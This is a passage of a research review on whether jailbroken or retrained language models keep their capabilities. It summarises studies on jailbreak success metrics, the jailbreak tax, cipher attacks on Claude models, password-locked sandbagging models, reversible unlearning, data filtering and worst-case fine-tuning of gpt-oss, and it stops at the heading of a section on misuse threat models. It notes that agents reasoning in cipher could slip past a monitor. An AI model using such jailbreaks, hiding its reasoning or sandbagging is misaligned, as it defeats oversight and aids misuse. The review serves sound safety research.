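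The researchers then tried 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 70B. Most scored low, usually far below the scores reported in the papers that introduced them. A few did well, notably PAIR and a method in which one model persuades another. If an attacker could pick the best of the 37 for each request, the average score would be between 0.95 and 0.99, depending on the model.

### Separating ability from willingness

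A jailbreak can score low because the model still refuses or because it answers badly. Souly and colleagues ran two experiments in which the models should rarely refuse, so that any difference in scores between jailbreaks would come from the quality of the answers.

In one experiment, they wrapped the 313 forbidden requests in each jailbreak and gave them to Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral 8×7B trained to remove its safety behaviour. Dolphin answers such requests without a jailbreak, so there is no refusal to overcome. In the other, they wrapped 171 harmless exam questions from MMLU in the same jailbreaks and gave them to GPT-4o. GPT-4o would not normally refuse these questions, and each has a known answer.

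The jailbreaks that made ordinary models most willing to answer forbidden requests also tended to lower Dolphin's scores and GPT-4o's exam results the most. Souly and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks generally harm capabilities, but they name PAIR and the persuasion method as exceptions that still produced good answers.

This is decent evidence that jailbreaks can reduce performance, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much. The pattern is a correlation across 37 jailbreaks, some of which reduce performance only a little. The MMLU experiment also assumes that GPT-4o won't refuse a harmless question because of its wrapping, since a refusal would look like a wrong answer. The Dolphin experiment avoids that problem but still relies on a language model to judge the answers. The models are now old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

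### What a success rate measures

The measurement problem that motivated StrongREJECT persists. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. Translating the requests into languages with little training data succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but in only 4 (2.7%) when a Qwen3 model graded the answers by StrongREJECT's instructions. The translation attack ranked first by the first measure and last by the second. In 31 of its 50 final answers, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English.

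The results also depend on how many attempts each attack gets. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request initially scored 64%, compared with 32% for one that uses nested fiction. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both attacks to five candidate answers per request, the fiction attack scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. They had also reduced the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

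In another test, they asked Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times without a jailbreak, at a common default setting for randomness. Every request got at least one answer without a refusal phrase. The Qwen3 grader classed at least one answer as harmful and useful for half of the requests, and an informal reading by hand put the share at about 42%. Some of the other answers were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. This is another reason to treat W as a probability, although the models were small, the sample was only 50 requests and nobody had validated the Qwen3 grader for this purpose.

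Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates are between different quantities or rely on poor measurements. A success rate of 90% may mean that 90% of answers were useful, or that 90% of requests got at least one answer without an apology. The success rates for PAIR and CodeAttack in the last section are therefore better evidence about willingness than about what an attacker would gain.

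### Making arithmetic forbidden

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out two problems with grading harmful answers. Judging whether a bomb design would work takes expertise that most graders, human or machine, don't have. Even an expert would need to know how good the answer would have been without the jailbreak, which is hard to find out when the normal model refuses.

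They got around both problems by making harmless subjects forbidden. They took 1,000 school maths problems and 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP, a test designed as a stand-in for knowledge relevant to weapons. They already knew the right answers, and they could measure how well each model did before anything was forbidden. They used three methods to make models refuse:

- A system prompt told the model not to answer questions on the subject.
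- Further training taught the model to refuse questions on the subject.
- GPT-4o reworded the maths problems so that they were about bombs or drug trafficking, with the same numbers, until Claude 3.5 Haiku refused them because of its own safety training.

The rewording might itself make a problem harder, so for the third method the researchers wrote a matching set of problems about unicorns and magic potions and used Haiku's accuracy on that set as the baseline. The other two methods used Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, but the researchers did not retrain the largest. The three methods produced refusal rates between 69.5% and 99.6% on the maths questions.

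Next, they attacked these models with eight kinds of jailbreak. They write BaseUtil for the model's accuracy before it learned or was told to refuse, and JailUtil for its accuracy on the questions where the jailbreak got an answer. The jailbreak tax is the share of normal accuracy that is lost:

$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

Llama 3.1 70B normally gets 93.9% of the school maths problems right. Jailbreaking it with PAIR cut that accuracy by as much as 91%, so the model was willing to answer but got only about 8.5% of the problems right (0.09 × 93.9). The largest loss Nikolić and colleagues report in any of their experiments is 92%.

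Other attacks barely reduced performance. When the researchers added a line to the system prompt that cancelled the ban, the model performed as well as before, so the ban itself had not damaged it. Many-shot prompting, which fills the prompt with dozens or hundreds of examples of a model answering forbidden questions, largely preserved accuracy, as did further training to undo the refusals.

How often an attack worked had no clear relation to its tax, the share of the model's accuracy that it removed. An attacker needs the model to comply and to be right, so the chance of getting a correct answer on one try is the attack's success rate multiplied by the model's accuracy under the attack. Ranking attacks by success rate alone can therefore put a worse attack first. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of questions right. An attack that makes it answer 95% of the time, but with a tax of 80%, lowers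 its accuracy to 18% and gives a correct answer 17% of the time (0.95 × 0.18). An attack that works only 40% of the time but has no tax gives one 36% of the time (0.40 × 0.90).

JailUtil counts only the questions that the model answered, so the tax may understate how much a rarely successful attack reduces performance. For example, many-shot prompting worked on fewer than 20% of the biology questions in one set-up, and the tax would be too low if those were the easier ones.

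### What the tax depends on

Nikolić and colleagues found no tendency for jailbreaks to reduce accuracy more on harder maths problems. On the hardest level of a competition set, Llama 3.1 70B lost more than 80% of its accuracy under PAIR, slightly less than it lost on the school problems.

For most attacks, the tax was about the same on Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% on the reworded maths problems, even though PAIR and a related attack called TAP got it to answer over 99% of the time. PAIR caused a much larger loss on Llama, but the model, the method of making it refuse and the baseline all differed, so we can't tell which of them accounts for the gap.

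The errors often look like ordinary bad reasoning. In one reworded problem, a worker's pay rose over 20 shipments, and Haiku had to find how much more he earned than a second worker at the start. It solved the innocent version correctly, getting 20 kilograms. Under a many-shot jailbreak, it gave a detailed explanation of the drug-trafficking version that a reader could easily have believed without checking the sums, but it split the shipments between pay rates for no reason and got 7.

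The result for PAIR seems to conflict with StrongREJECT, in which PAIR was among the few attacks that produced good answers. The two studies probably measured different things. StrongREJECT's requests are open-ended, so a reworded request can still get a specific and convincing answer, but a maths problem has one right answer, and changing one condition is enough to lose it. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) similarly argues that disguising a request can corrupt its original meaning or lead the model to invent things. But lost information is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Nikolić and colleagues also tried telling the attacking model to leave the question alone and change only the text around it.

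How much accuracy a model loses when its weights are changed depends heavily on the method. Nikolić and colleagues found almost no loss from further training, but they trained their models on ordinary questions and answers in the forbidden subject, which is good practice for the test. In *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) instead trained two small models to imitate harmful answers, using 64 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's score on school maths fell from 84.6% to 0.7%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 71.3% to 9.1%. When they removed the refusal direction from the Llama model's weights, it still scored 84.2%, which agrees with Arditi and colleagues' findings. A jailbreak prompt doesn't change the weights at all, so any loss of accuracy under a prompt must have another cause.

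### Anthropic's study of stronger models

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of measurement on five Anthropic models, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. They tested Opus 4.6 both in its standard form and with maximum thinking, which let it write out long reasoning before answering.

The researchers collected 28 jailbreaks. Some came from published papers, but most came from people paid to attack Anthropic's systems, including participants in a bug bounty programme and testers at the British and American government institutes for AI safety. Nineteen used a cipher to hide the request, the answer or both. The rest relied on methods such as roleplay, false context and adversarial strings.

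The questions were harmless, as in the other studies, and came from five multiple-choice tests:

- GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions that need a lot of reasoning.
- WMDP Bio mostly tests recall of biology.
- VCT Text covers practical virology.
- ProtocolQA asks about laboratory procedures.
- CloningScenarios has long problems about assembling DNA.

For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking the question, such as telling the model to reason step by step or to decode the text first, and kept the best score. They did the same without a jailbreak to get the baseline. This is meant to model an attacker who puts effort into the prompt. Trying several ways of asking made a difference, since no single one was best in more than about 20% of cases.

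Their measure is the same ratio as the jailbreak tax, except that it also counts unanswered questions. The table shows the figures behind the averages for the weakest and strongest set-ups. "Plain" is the percentage of correct answers without a jailbreak, and "jailbroken" is the average percentage across all 28 jailbreaks.

| Test | Haiku 4.5, plain | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Share lost | Opus 4.6 thinking, plain | Opus 4.6 thinking, jailbroken | Share lost |
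|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6 | 39.1 | 39.5% | 92.4 | 87.3 | 5.5% |
| WMDP Bio | 82.2 | 55.1 | 33.0% | 89.9 | 87.8 | 2.3% |
| VCT Text | 47.9 | 32.7 | 31.7% | 71.9 | 67.4 | 6.3% |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7 | 37.5 | 30.2% | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0.0% |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6 | 39.7 | 31.1% | 97.0 | 73.2 | 24.5% |
| Mean | | | 33.1% | | | 7.7% |

For Haiku on GPQA Diamond, the loss is (64.6 − 39.1) / 64.6, or 39.5%. The same calculation gives average losses of 24.3% for Sonnet 4, 18.6% for Sonnet 4.5, 11.8% for Opus 4.5 and 11.4% for Opus 4.6 without extended thinking. The loss falls at every step as the models get more capable, although by only 0.4 percentage points between the last two.

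CloningScenarios is the exception. It accounts for well over half of the strongest set-up's total loss, and without it the average loss would be 3.5% instead of 7.7%. With maximum thinking, Opus 4.6's plain score on this test rose from 75.8% to 97.0%, while its jailbroken score rose only from 62.7% to 73.2%, so the relative loss grew. The problems are also very long, and the typical jailbreak added almost 16,000 tokens to a question, compared with about 1,300 to 2,200 on the other tests. The plain scores are all multiples of 1/33, which suggests that the test has only about 33 questions, each worth about three percentage points.

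Even so, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking scored higher on all five tests while jailbroken than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. At least on questions like these, a user would have done better with a strong jailbroken model than with a weaker cooperative one.

An average over 28 jailbreaks also doesn't describe what a determined attacker would get, because attackers can choose which jailbreak to use. The strongest attack that Zhu and colleagues tested against deployed filters reduced accuracy almost not at all. Most of the 28 don't get past Anthropic's current filters, so some of the average performance loss comes from attacks that would fail in practice.

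### Reading a cipher and thinking in one

Much of the improvement comes from models getting better at decoding ciphers. Zhu and colleagues examined three models' GPQA Diamond transcripts and found that success at decoding a cipher correlated strongly with answering correctly (r = 0.79). Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. A model that can't decode a question can't use its knowledge of biology to answer it and can only guess among the options.

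Most jailbreaks without a cipher reduced Haiku 4.5's performance considerably, but from Sonnet 4 upwards the loss stayed in single digits. The loss from complicated ciphers shrank more slowly, and a few of these ciphers remained hard for every model.

Among the stronger models, scores tended to fall more on tests that need more reasoning. Averaged over all models, scores fell 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling a complicated jailbreak may compete with reasoning, so that small mistakes build up over several steps. They didn't test this explanation, and because they used only five tests, they call the pattern suggestive. It is also in slight tension with the earlier finding that scores didn't fall more on harder maths problems, although difficulty isn't quite the same as the amount of reasoning required.

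Models lose more performance when they must reason in a cipher as well as read it. Guo, Sleight and Roger's *All Code, No Thought* (2025), as Zhu and colleagues summarise it, found that models reason badly when they have to write out their reasoning in a cipher, even one they can translate accurately. A model that can decode the question first and then reason in ordinary language avoids most of this additional loss. This may be one reason extended thinking helped Opus 4.6 so much on GPQA Diamond, where it cut the loss from 17.5% to 5.5%.

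### Longer tasks

All the tests described so far require a single answer. Zhu and colleagues also ran a preliminary test in which an agent based on Opus 4.6 had to complete open-ended biology tasks by calling tools and giving work to other agents. They used a helpful-only version of the model, without refusal training, so that no one would mistake a refusal for a lack of skill.

When the researchers used their usual jailbreaks, the agent decoded the instruction once and then did everything else in plain language. A monitor could easily have spotted that, so the researchers also told the agent to keep thinking and communicating in the cipher. Without a jailbreak, the agent's average score over 30 tasks was 58.6%. Across nine jailbreaks, it lost an average of 40.0% of that score, which brings it to about 35%. The same model lost 8% to 15% on the single-answer tests.

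The losses ranged from 1.7% for a simple cipher to 75.6% for an attack that used no cipher. Attacks without ciphers also reduced performance, so thinking in cipher can't be the only cause. One attack that reduced performance only slightly on ordinary questions reduced it much more here, apparently because part of its text overrode the agent's instructions.

This result could be biased in either direction. The agents stayed in cipher for only 27.5% to 76.5% of their turns, depending on the cipher, so a monitor could still have read much of their work, and full secrecy might have reduced performance more. But Zhu and colleagues adapted the attacks to agents in only one way, and a skilled attacker might find a better one. Nikolić and colleagues mention that AgentHarm, an earlier benchmark for misused agents, found little loss, though it tried only one jailbreak. Long tasks probably give a jailbreak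 more chances to interfere with the work, but 40% shouldn't be treated as a stable estimate.

### Why the studies disagree about larger models

In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues wrote that more capable models don't have a lower jailbreak tax. A year later, Zhu and colleagues found that they do, but both results can be right.

The studies' results probably differ mainly because they used different attacks. The largest performance losses in the 2025 study came from PAIR and TAP, in which another model rewrites the question or the text around it. If the rewriting drops a condition from a maths problem, even a more capable model can't recover it. A cipher keeps all the information but makes it harder to read, so a more capable model does much better. Nineteen of the 28 attacks in the 2026 study used ciphers, and none of the 28 needed a language model to write it, so the study didn't include the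 kind of attack that had reduced performance most in 2025.

The two studies also tested different models. Nikolić and colleagues compared three sizes from one generation of Llama, and the largest was only slightly better than the middle one at the tasks tested (95.1% against 93.9% on school maths, and 82.8% against 79.2% on biology), so comparing those two could show little about the effect of a large gain in capability. Zhu and colleagues compared models whose scores on GPQA Diamond without a jailbreak ran from 64.6% to 92.4%, and ranked them by capability rather than number of parameters. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama was noticeably weaker than the other two and had a similar jailbreak tax, so the choice of models can't fully explain why the studies' results differ.

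Prompting may also have hidden some of what the earlier models could do. Nikolić and colleagues asked each question in a prescribed format, while Zhu and colleagues kept the best of ten approaches. Zhu and colleagues report that using only one approach would have lowered the jailbroken scores by several percentage points for most attacks. Instructions to decode first also helped the stronger models most and rarely helped the weakest. A study with one fixed prompt would therefore tend to understate a stronger model's advantage.

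The test format also affects the size of the measured loss. Random guessing scores about 25% on a test with four options. Llama 3.1 70B normally scored 79.2% on biology, so a jailbreak that reduced it to guessing would produce a jailbreak tax of about 68%. On maths problems with a free numerical answer, guessing scores almost nothing, so the tax can approach 100%. All of Zhu and colleagues' main tests were multiple-choice. The two-turn approaches also gave the answer options in plain language in the second turn, which gave a confused model some help.

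A fair test would run PAIR on the newer Claude models and the ciphers on several sizes of Llama. Nobody seems to have replicated the 2026 trend on another company's models yet. Zhu and colleagues expect it to hold elsewhere, but they list as limitations that they tested only one model family and used harmless biology questions as a proxy for harmful ones. All four work at Anthropic, though their conclusion doesn't flatter the company, since it removes a reason to think that jailbroken Claude models are less dangerous.

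For now, the claim that stronger models lose less is well supported for ciphers on Claude models and answers of moderate length. It is much less certain for attacks that rewrite the question, or for long tasks. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on a jailbreak making a model worse unless they have tested that particular combination of model, jailbreak and task. That seems right even if the trend turns out to be narrower than they expect. (Whether a correct answer would actually help an attacker is another matter.)

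### The same weights with a different score

A jailbreak prompt affects how much of a model's capability appears in an answer, but it doesn't change the underlying capability because it doesn't alter the model's weights. If Llama 3.1 70B gets 8.5% of its maths problems right under PAIR, the same model still gets 93.9% right when asked normally.

On the same questions and with the same 28 jailbreaks, Opus 4.6's average performance loss was 11.4% without extended thinking and 7.7% with it. The loss therefore depends on the model, the task and the way of asking as well as the attack.

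Microsoft is right that a jailbreak gives a model no new capability, if capability means what the weights support. But its Skeleton Key post goes too far in describing a jailbroken model's output as revealing the extent of its knowledge or ability. The model may be able to do much more than it manages under an awkward prompt. In the notation used earlier, C should stand for performance under the prompt in question, so an attack that raises W can also lower C. A low score under a jailbreak is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a skill.

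## Hidden skills, missing skills and retraining

A model can attempt a task without refusing and still do it badly, either because training has hidden a skill that its weights still support or because it never learned the skill. The two cases look the same from the outside. Researchers usually tell them apart by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) and measuring how much data it takes before performance improves.

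### Skills behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, hid skills in models so that they would know the skills were there. They say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so, and a prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't itself supply the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

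To hide a skill, they trained a model on two sets of examples at once:

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x, y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{weak}}(x)\} \,\cup\, \{(\text{pwd} + x + \text{pwd},\, y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

Here $x$ is a problem and $y$ is the answer the model is trained to give. That answer comes from a strong model ($\pi^{\text{strong}}$) when the password is present and from a weak one ($\pi^{\text{weak}}$) otherwise. In the programming task, the trained model had 7 billion parameters but coded like one with 1 billion unless it was given the password. It didn't refuse to write programs, but it wrote bad ones, so someone who tested it in the ordinary way would have concluded that it couldn't code.

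Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the skill without the password. On programming and maths, fine-tuning on a single good solution often restored most of the hidden performance. One solution can't teach a model to program, so the training must have changed whether the model used a skill it already had. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a full solution. Training on one subject also tended to unlock others, even when each subject had its own password.

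One limit of the method is the quality of the examples. When the examples came from a mediocre model, Llama 7B, the locked model did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than it did with the password, and adding more examples didn't help. Evaluators may therefore underestimate a model's hidden ability if their examples show less skill than the model has. This would become a serious problem if models had hidden skills beyond those of the people testing them.

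Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which requires a way to recognise correct answers among the model's own attempts but no examples of good answers. It recovered most of the performance on programming and on explaining errors in code, but did worse on maths, where the locked model almost never produced a correct solution. In one of their methods, each round sampled 640 attempts and trained on the best 64. A model that got one attempt in 10,000 right would need about 16 rounds, on average, to produce one correct answer. Reinforcement learning achieved nothing when the locked model produced random text.

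These locks may also be unusually easy to open. In a toy task, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that got it later, although the amount was still small. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may give up their skills more readily than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. (Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability.)

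Work from 2026 has tried to recover hidden skills without training. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes locks installed in three open models by prompting, supervised training, reinforcement learning and circuit breaking. Circuit breaking pushes a model's internal representations away from their original values. Editing activations while the model ran brought back the skill in many of these cases. Because the weights never changed, this is stronger evidence that the skill was already there than recovering it by fine-tuning would be. But the approach may need a good reference to copy from. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), the reference for password-locked models comes from runs with the password, which an outside tester wouldn't have. That study also treats circuit-broken models as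 the limit of its method.

### Unlearning that mostly hides

Developers would like to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that no jailbreak could reach it. Attempts to do this after training are called unlearning. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tests whether unlearning removes knowledge or, like refusal training, only makes it harder to reach.

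The researchers compared three versions of Zephyr-7B, a small open model. One was trained with RMU, a leading unlearning method that scrambles the model's activations on hazardous topics so that it writes gibberish. Another was trained with NPO, which steers the model away from the correct answers. The third had only ordinary refusal training, using DPO. The researchers then tried to recover the original score on the biology part of WMDP, where random guessing gets 25%. They counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so refusals couldn't lower the score.

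| Correct answers (the original model got 64.4%) | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the treatment | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Then fine-tuned on 10 examples without the hazardous material | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Or with certain internal directions removed | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Or with an adversarial string before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

The ten examples came from a set that excluded the hazardous material by design, so they could hardly have taught it. One way to summarise the result is the share of the lost score that came back:

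$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{after retraining} - \text{before retraining}}{\text{original} - \text{before retraining}}$$

For RMU this is (61.6 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9), or 92%. The same calculation gives 80% for refusal training and 66% for NPO, so RMU, which is supposed to remove knowledge, was easier to undo than refusal training. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered completely. Removing directions from the activations, an extension of the work on the refusal direction, also restored RMU's score completely, without changing the weights.

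The adversarial string is the most relevant evidence of what a jailbreak can do, because it is only an input. With access to the weights, the researchers optimised the string on six questions to stop the model from recognising the topic as hazardous, and it also worked on many others. So a jailbreak can sometimes raise a model's performance as well as its willingness, when an earlier intervention has lowered performance below what the weights support.

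The scores probably overstate what an attacker would get, though. Some strings let the model hold a conversation again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The strings that worked best on the multiple-choice questions didn't always restore normal conversation.

NPO held up best against most of the attacks, and Łucki and colleagues see signs that it removes knowledge more deeply. It also harmed the model's other abilities more, cutting its MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU cut it to 57.1%.

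### Keeping the knowledge out

Knowledge is hard to remove from a model that has already learned it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the learning instead. They filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a long list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version used a classifier to check some of the flagged documents and restore those it judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the models did no worse on unrelated tests.

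O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights, each on a small batch of text) and about 300 million tokens of this training. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, have usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of these, circuit breaking, but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged.

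In absolute terms, this isn't much resistance. One attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think good training data would be harder to get. The WMDP data and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, and they are a fairly harmless stand-in for really dangerous material. The models were also weak for their size, and the tests only checked whether they could pick out facts.

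Filtering training data seems to reduce a model's knowledge but not its willingness to cause harm. Models trained on text filtered for toxic content were not reliably harder to turn toxic, and were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to attempt a harmful request. In the notation used earlier, filtering can lower C (capability) for a subject, but the developer still has to train W (willingness) separately.

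In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens instead of whole documents, partly because models can learn from small fragments of text. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, learned some French from a few phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford use medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they were able to train were too small to show real dangerous capabilities.

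Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Encouragingly, the gap widened as models grew from 61 million parameters, but even the largest was tiny compared with current commercial models. The 7,000-fold figure also measures how inefficiently the model learned medicine during training, so an attacker wouldn't necessarily need 7,000 times the effort to restore that knowledge. Rathi and Radford report a more modest advantage against hostile fine-tuning, with filtering about ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method. They also found that filtered models were easier to train to refuse medical questions than the unfiltered one.

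*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measures how much computing it takes to restore knowledge that was removed by filtering the training data of models trained on protein sequences. *DETER* (2026) explores whether developers could use the excluded text to make a model harder to retrain.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if the prompt contains it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, models trained on filtered data did well. Circuit breaking made models bad at using the abstract even when it contained the answer, and combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone. None of the defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned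 the model and supplied the abstract.

Microsoft's claim needs a qualification, because a model can be given information it wasn't trained on. A jailbreak can't make a model recall a paper that was filtered out of its training data, so a compliant answer will probably be wrong. But the attacker can put the paper in the same prompt, or the application may give the model a search tool that finds it. The model then answers correctly, although its weights haven't changed. The paper plays the same role as the dictionary in Greenblatt and colleagues' translation example, and whether supplying it counts as giving the model a capability is mostly a matter of definition. This may not help the attacker much, because someone who can find the right passage could often read it without a model.

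This weakness of filtering may even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and connect it to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users. If an untrusted user jailbroke the model, it would still lack both the knowledge and permission to access the database.

### What OpenAI's worst-case training added

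When a developer releases a model's weights, attackers no longer need a jailbreak. They can fine-tune the model to stop refusing and try to make it better at something harmful. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, all at OpenAI, did both to gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models the company was preparing to release. They wanted to estimate how much harm an attacker could do with the model before the company decided whether to publish it. They assumed the attacker had expertise in reinforcement learning, relevant data and millions of dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

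Researchers trained a model to be helpful-only, using extra reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while the model kept its scores on tests such as GPQA. This agrees with Nikolić and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning has a low jailbreak tax, meaning that it causes little loss of capability.

To add skill in biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser, answer specialist questions and find deliberate mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses in purpose-built software.

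The biology scores rose substantially. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, so its score did not measure what it knew. The retrained model beat the expert baseline of about 20% on those questions. The released model would attempt to find mistakes in protocols, and on that task the retrained model still fell short of human experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser, so much of the gain came from willingness and access to a tool, and less from new skill in the weights.

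The cybersecurity results fit this explanation. The original model never refused these tasks, so there was no refusal to remove. Browsing rarely helped. After training, the model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. Without hints, it solved none of the exercises that required attacking a small simulated network. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early. Training on examples from a stronger model, or letting the model choose among several possible next steps, added no more than four percentage points.

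The retrained model did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time, on every internal biology and cybersecurity test except one, where it scored one point higher. On separate biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the retrained model had not reached "High" capability, OpenAI's threshold for serious risk, in either field.

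The comparison with other open models is less reliable because Wallace and colleagues retrained only their own model, and DeepSeek's might also have improved with retraining. They acknowledge this limitation. They also note that their training data was limited, and that more pre-training on biology might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning didn't. The rankings are more than a year old and don't describe the risk from today's open models. But the method still applies, because testing only the released version of an open model can miss most of what attackers could get from it.

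OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of some biology text. Wallace and colleagues found no clear loss of skill in biology when they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without the halving. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the text on a subject leaves a model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of it.

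Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that developers should set more cautious capability limits before releasing open weights than they would for closed models. A developer can't recall published weights, and one person who removes a model's safeguards can share the result with everyone else. Tse and colleagues add that retraining the largest open models takes a lot of money and expertise, so for frontier models this risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which releases open models.

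### Telling a hidden skill from a missing one

The type of training used doesn't show whether it revealed a skill or added one. Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning both to remove refusals and to teach biology. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues more generally that supervised examples can teach new behaviour, and that reinforcement learning can merely make existing behaviour more common. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions of the difference, but a rougher test is enough for most purposes.

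One way to tell whether a skill is hidden or missing is to give the model training that is too small, too weak or too unrelated to teach the skill, and see whether performance returns. If it does, the skill was almost certainly already there. One example could be enough to restore programming performance in the password-locked models, and ten examples restored 92% of the RMU model's lost score. The test is much more informative with a control model that lacks the skill and gets the same training. Training on Wikipedia text restored the circuit-broken models' performance but did not improve the filtered models', which is good evidence that the circuit-broken models had kept their knowledge and the filtered models had never acquired it.

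Without a control, a higher score after retraining can be mistaken for evidence that a model knew the facts all along. On the original WMDP biology questions, always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, expecting to make them worse, but the models' scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to exploit patterns in the questions, so they removed many of the guessable ones from their main tests.

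If retraining doesn't restore performance, the test is inconclusive, because the examples may have been poor or the lock may be hard to break. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a test model, built around a classifier, that is meant to resist elicitation by training as far as possible. Supervised fine-tuning can fail even though *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes it as a strong method and the one researchers use most. O'Brien and colleagues say that their attacks give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker might recover.

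If a filtered model answered well after training on 300 million tokens about the subject, the result would be hard to interpret, because the model might have learned the subject from that training. Partial recovery is also ambiguous. NPO's 66% after ten examples could mean that some knowledge was gone or that ten examples were too few. The second is more likely, because 1,000 examples produced full recovery.

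Some skills are also hard to classify as hidden or missing. The retrained gpt-oss could solve many separate hacking exercises but couldn't combine the steps into an attack across a network. Its weights may support most of the steps, but it isn't clear that they support a full attack. Better software around the model might supply what was missing without any retraining.

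## Misuse threat models and the filters around a model

A jailbreak may get a correct answer out of a model with a dangerous skill, but the answer harms no one until someone uses it. Developers therefore plan around threat models, which state who is attacking, what access they have, what they want, and who would be harmed. In the misuse cases that worry developers most, the attacker is a user who wants help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and the victims may never have used the system. Microsoft's Skeleton Key post rules out leaks of other users' data and takeovers of the system, but not this kind of harm.

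### From a jailbreak to harm

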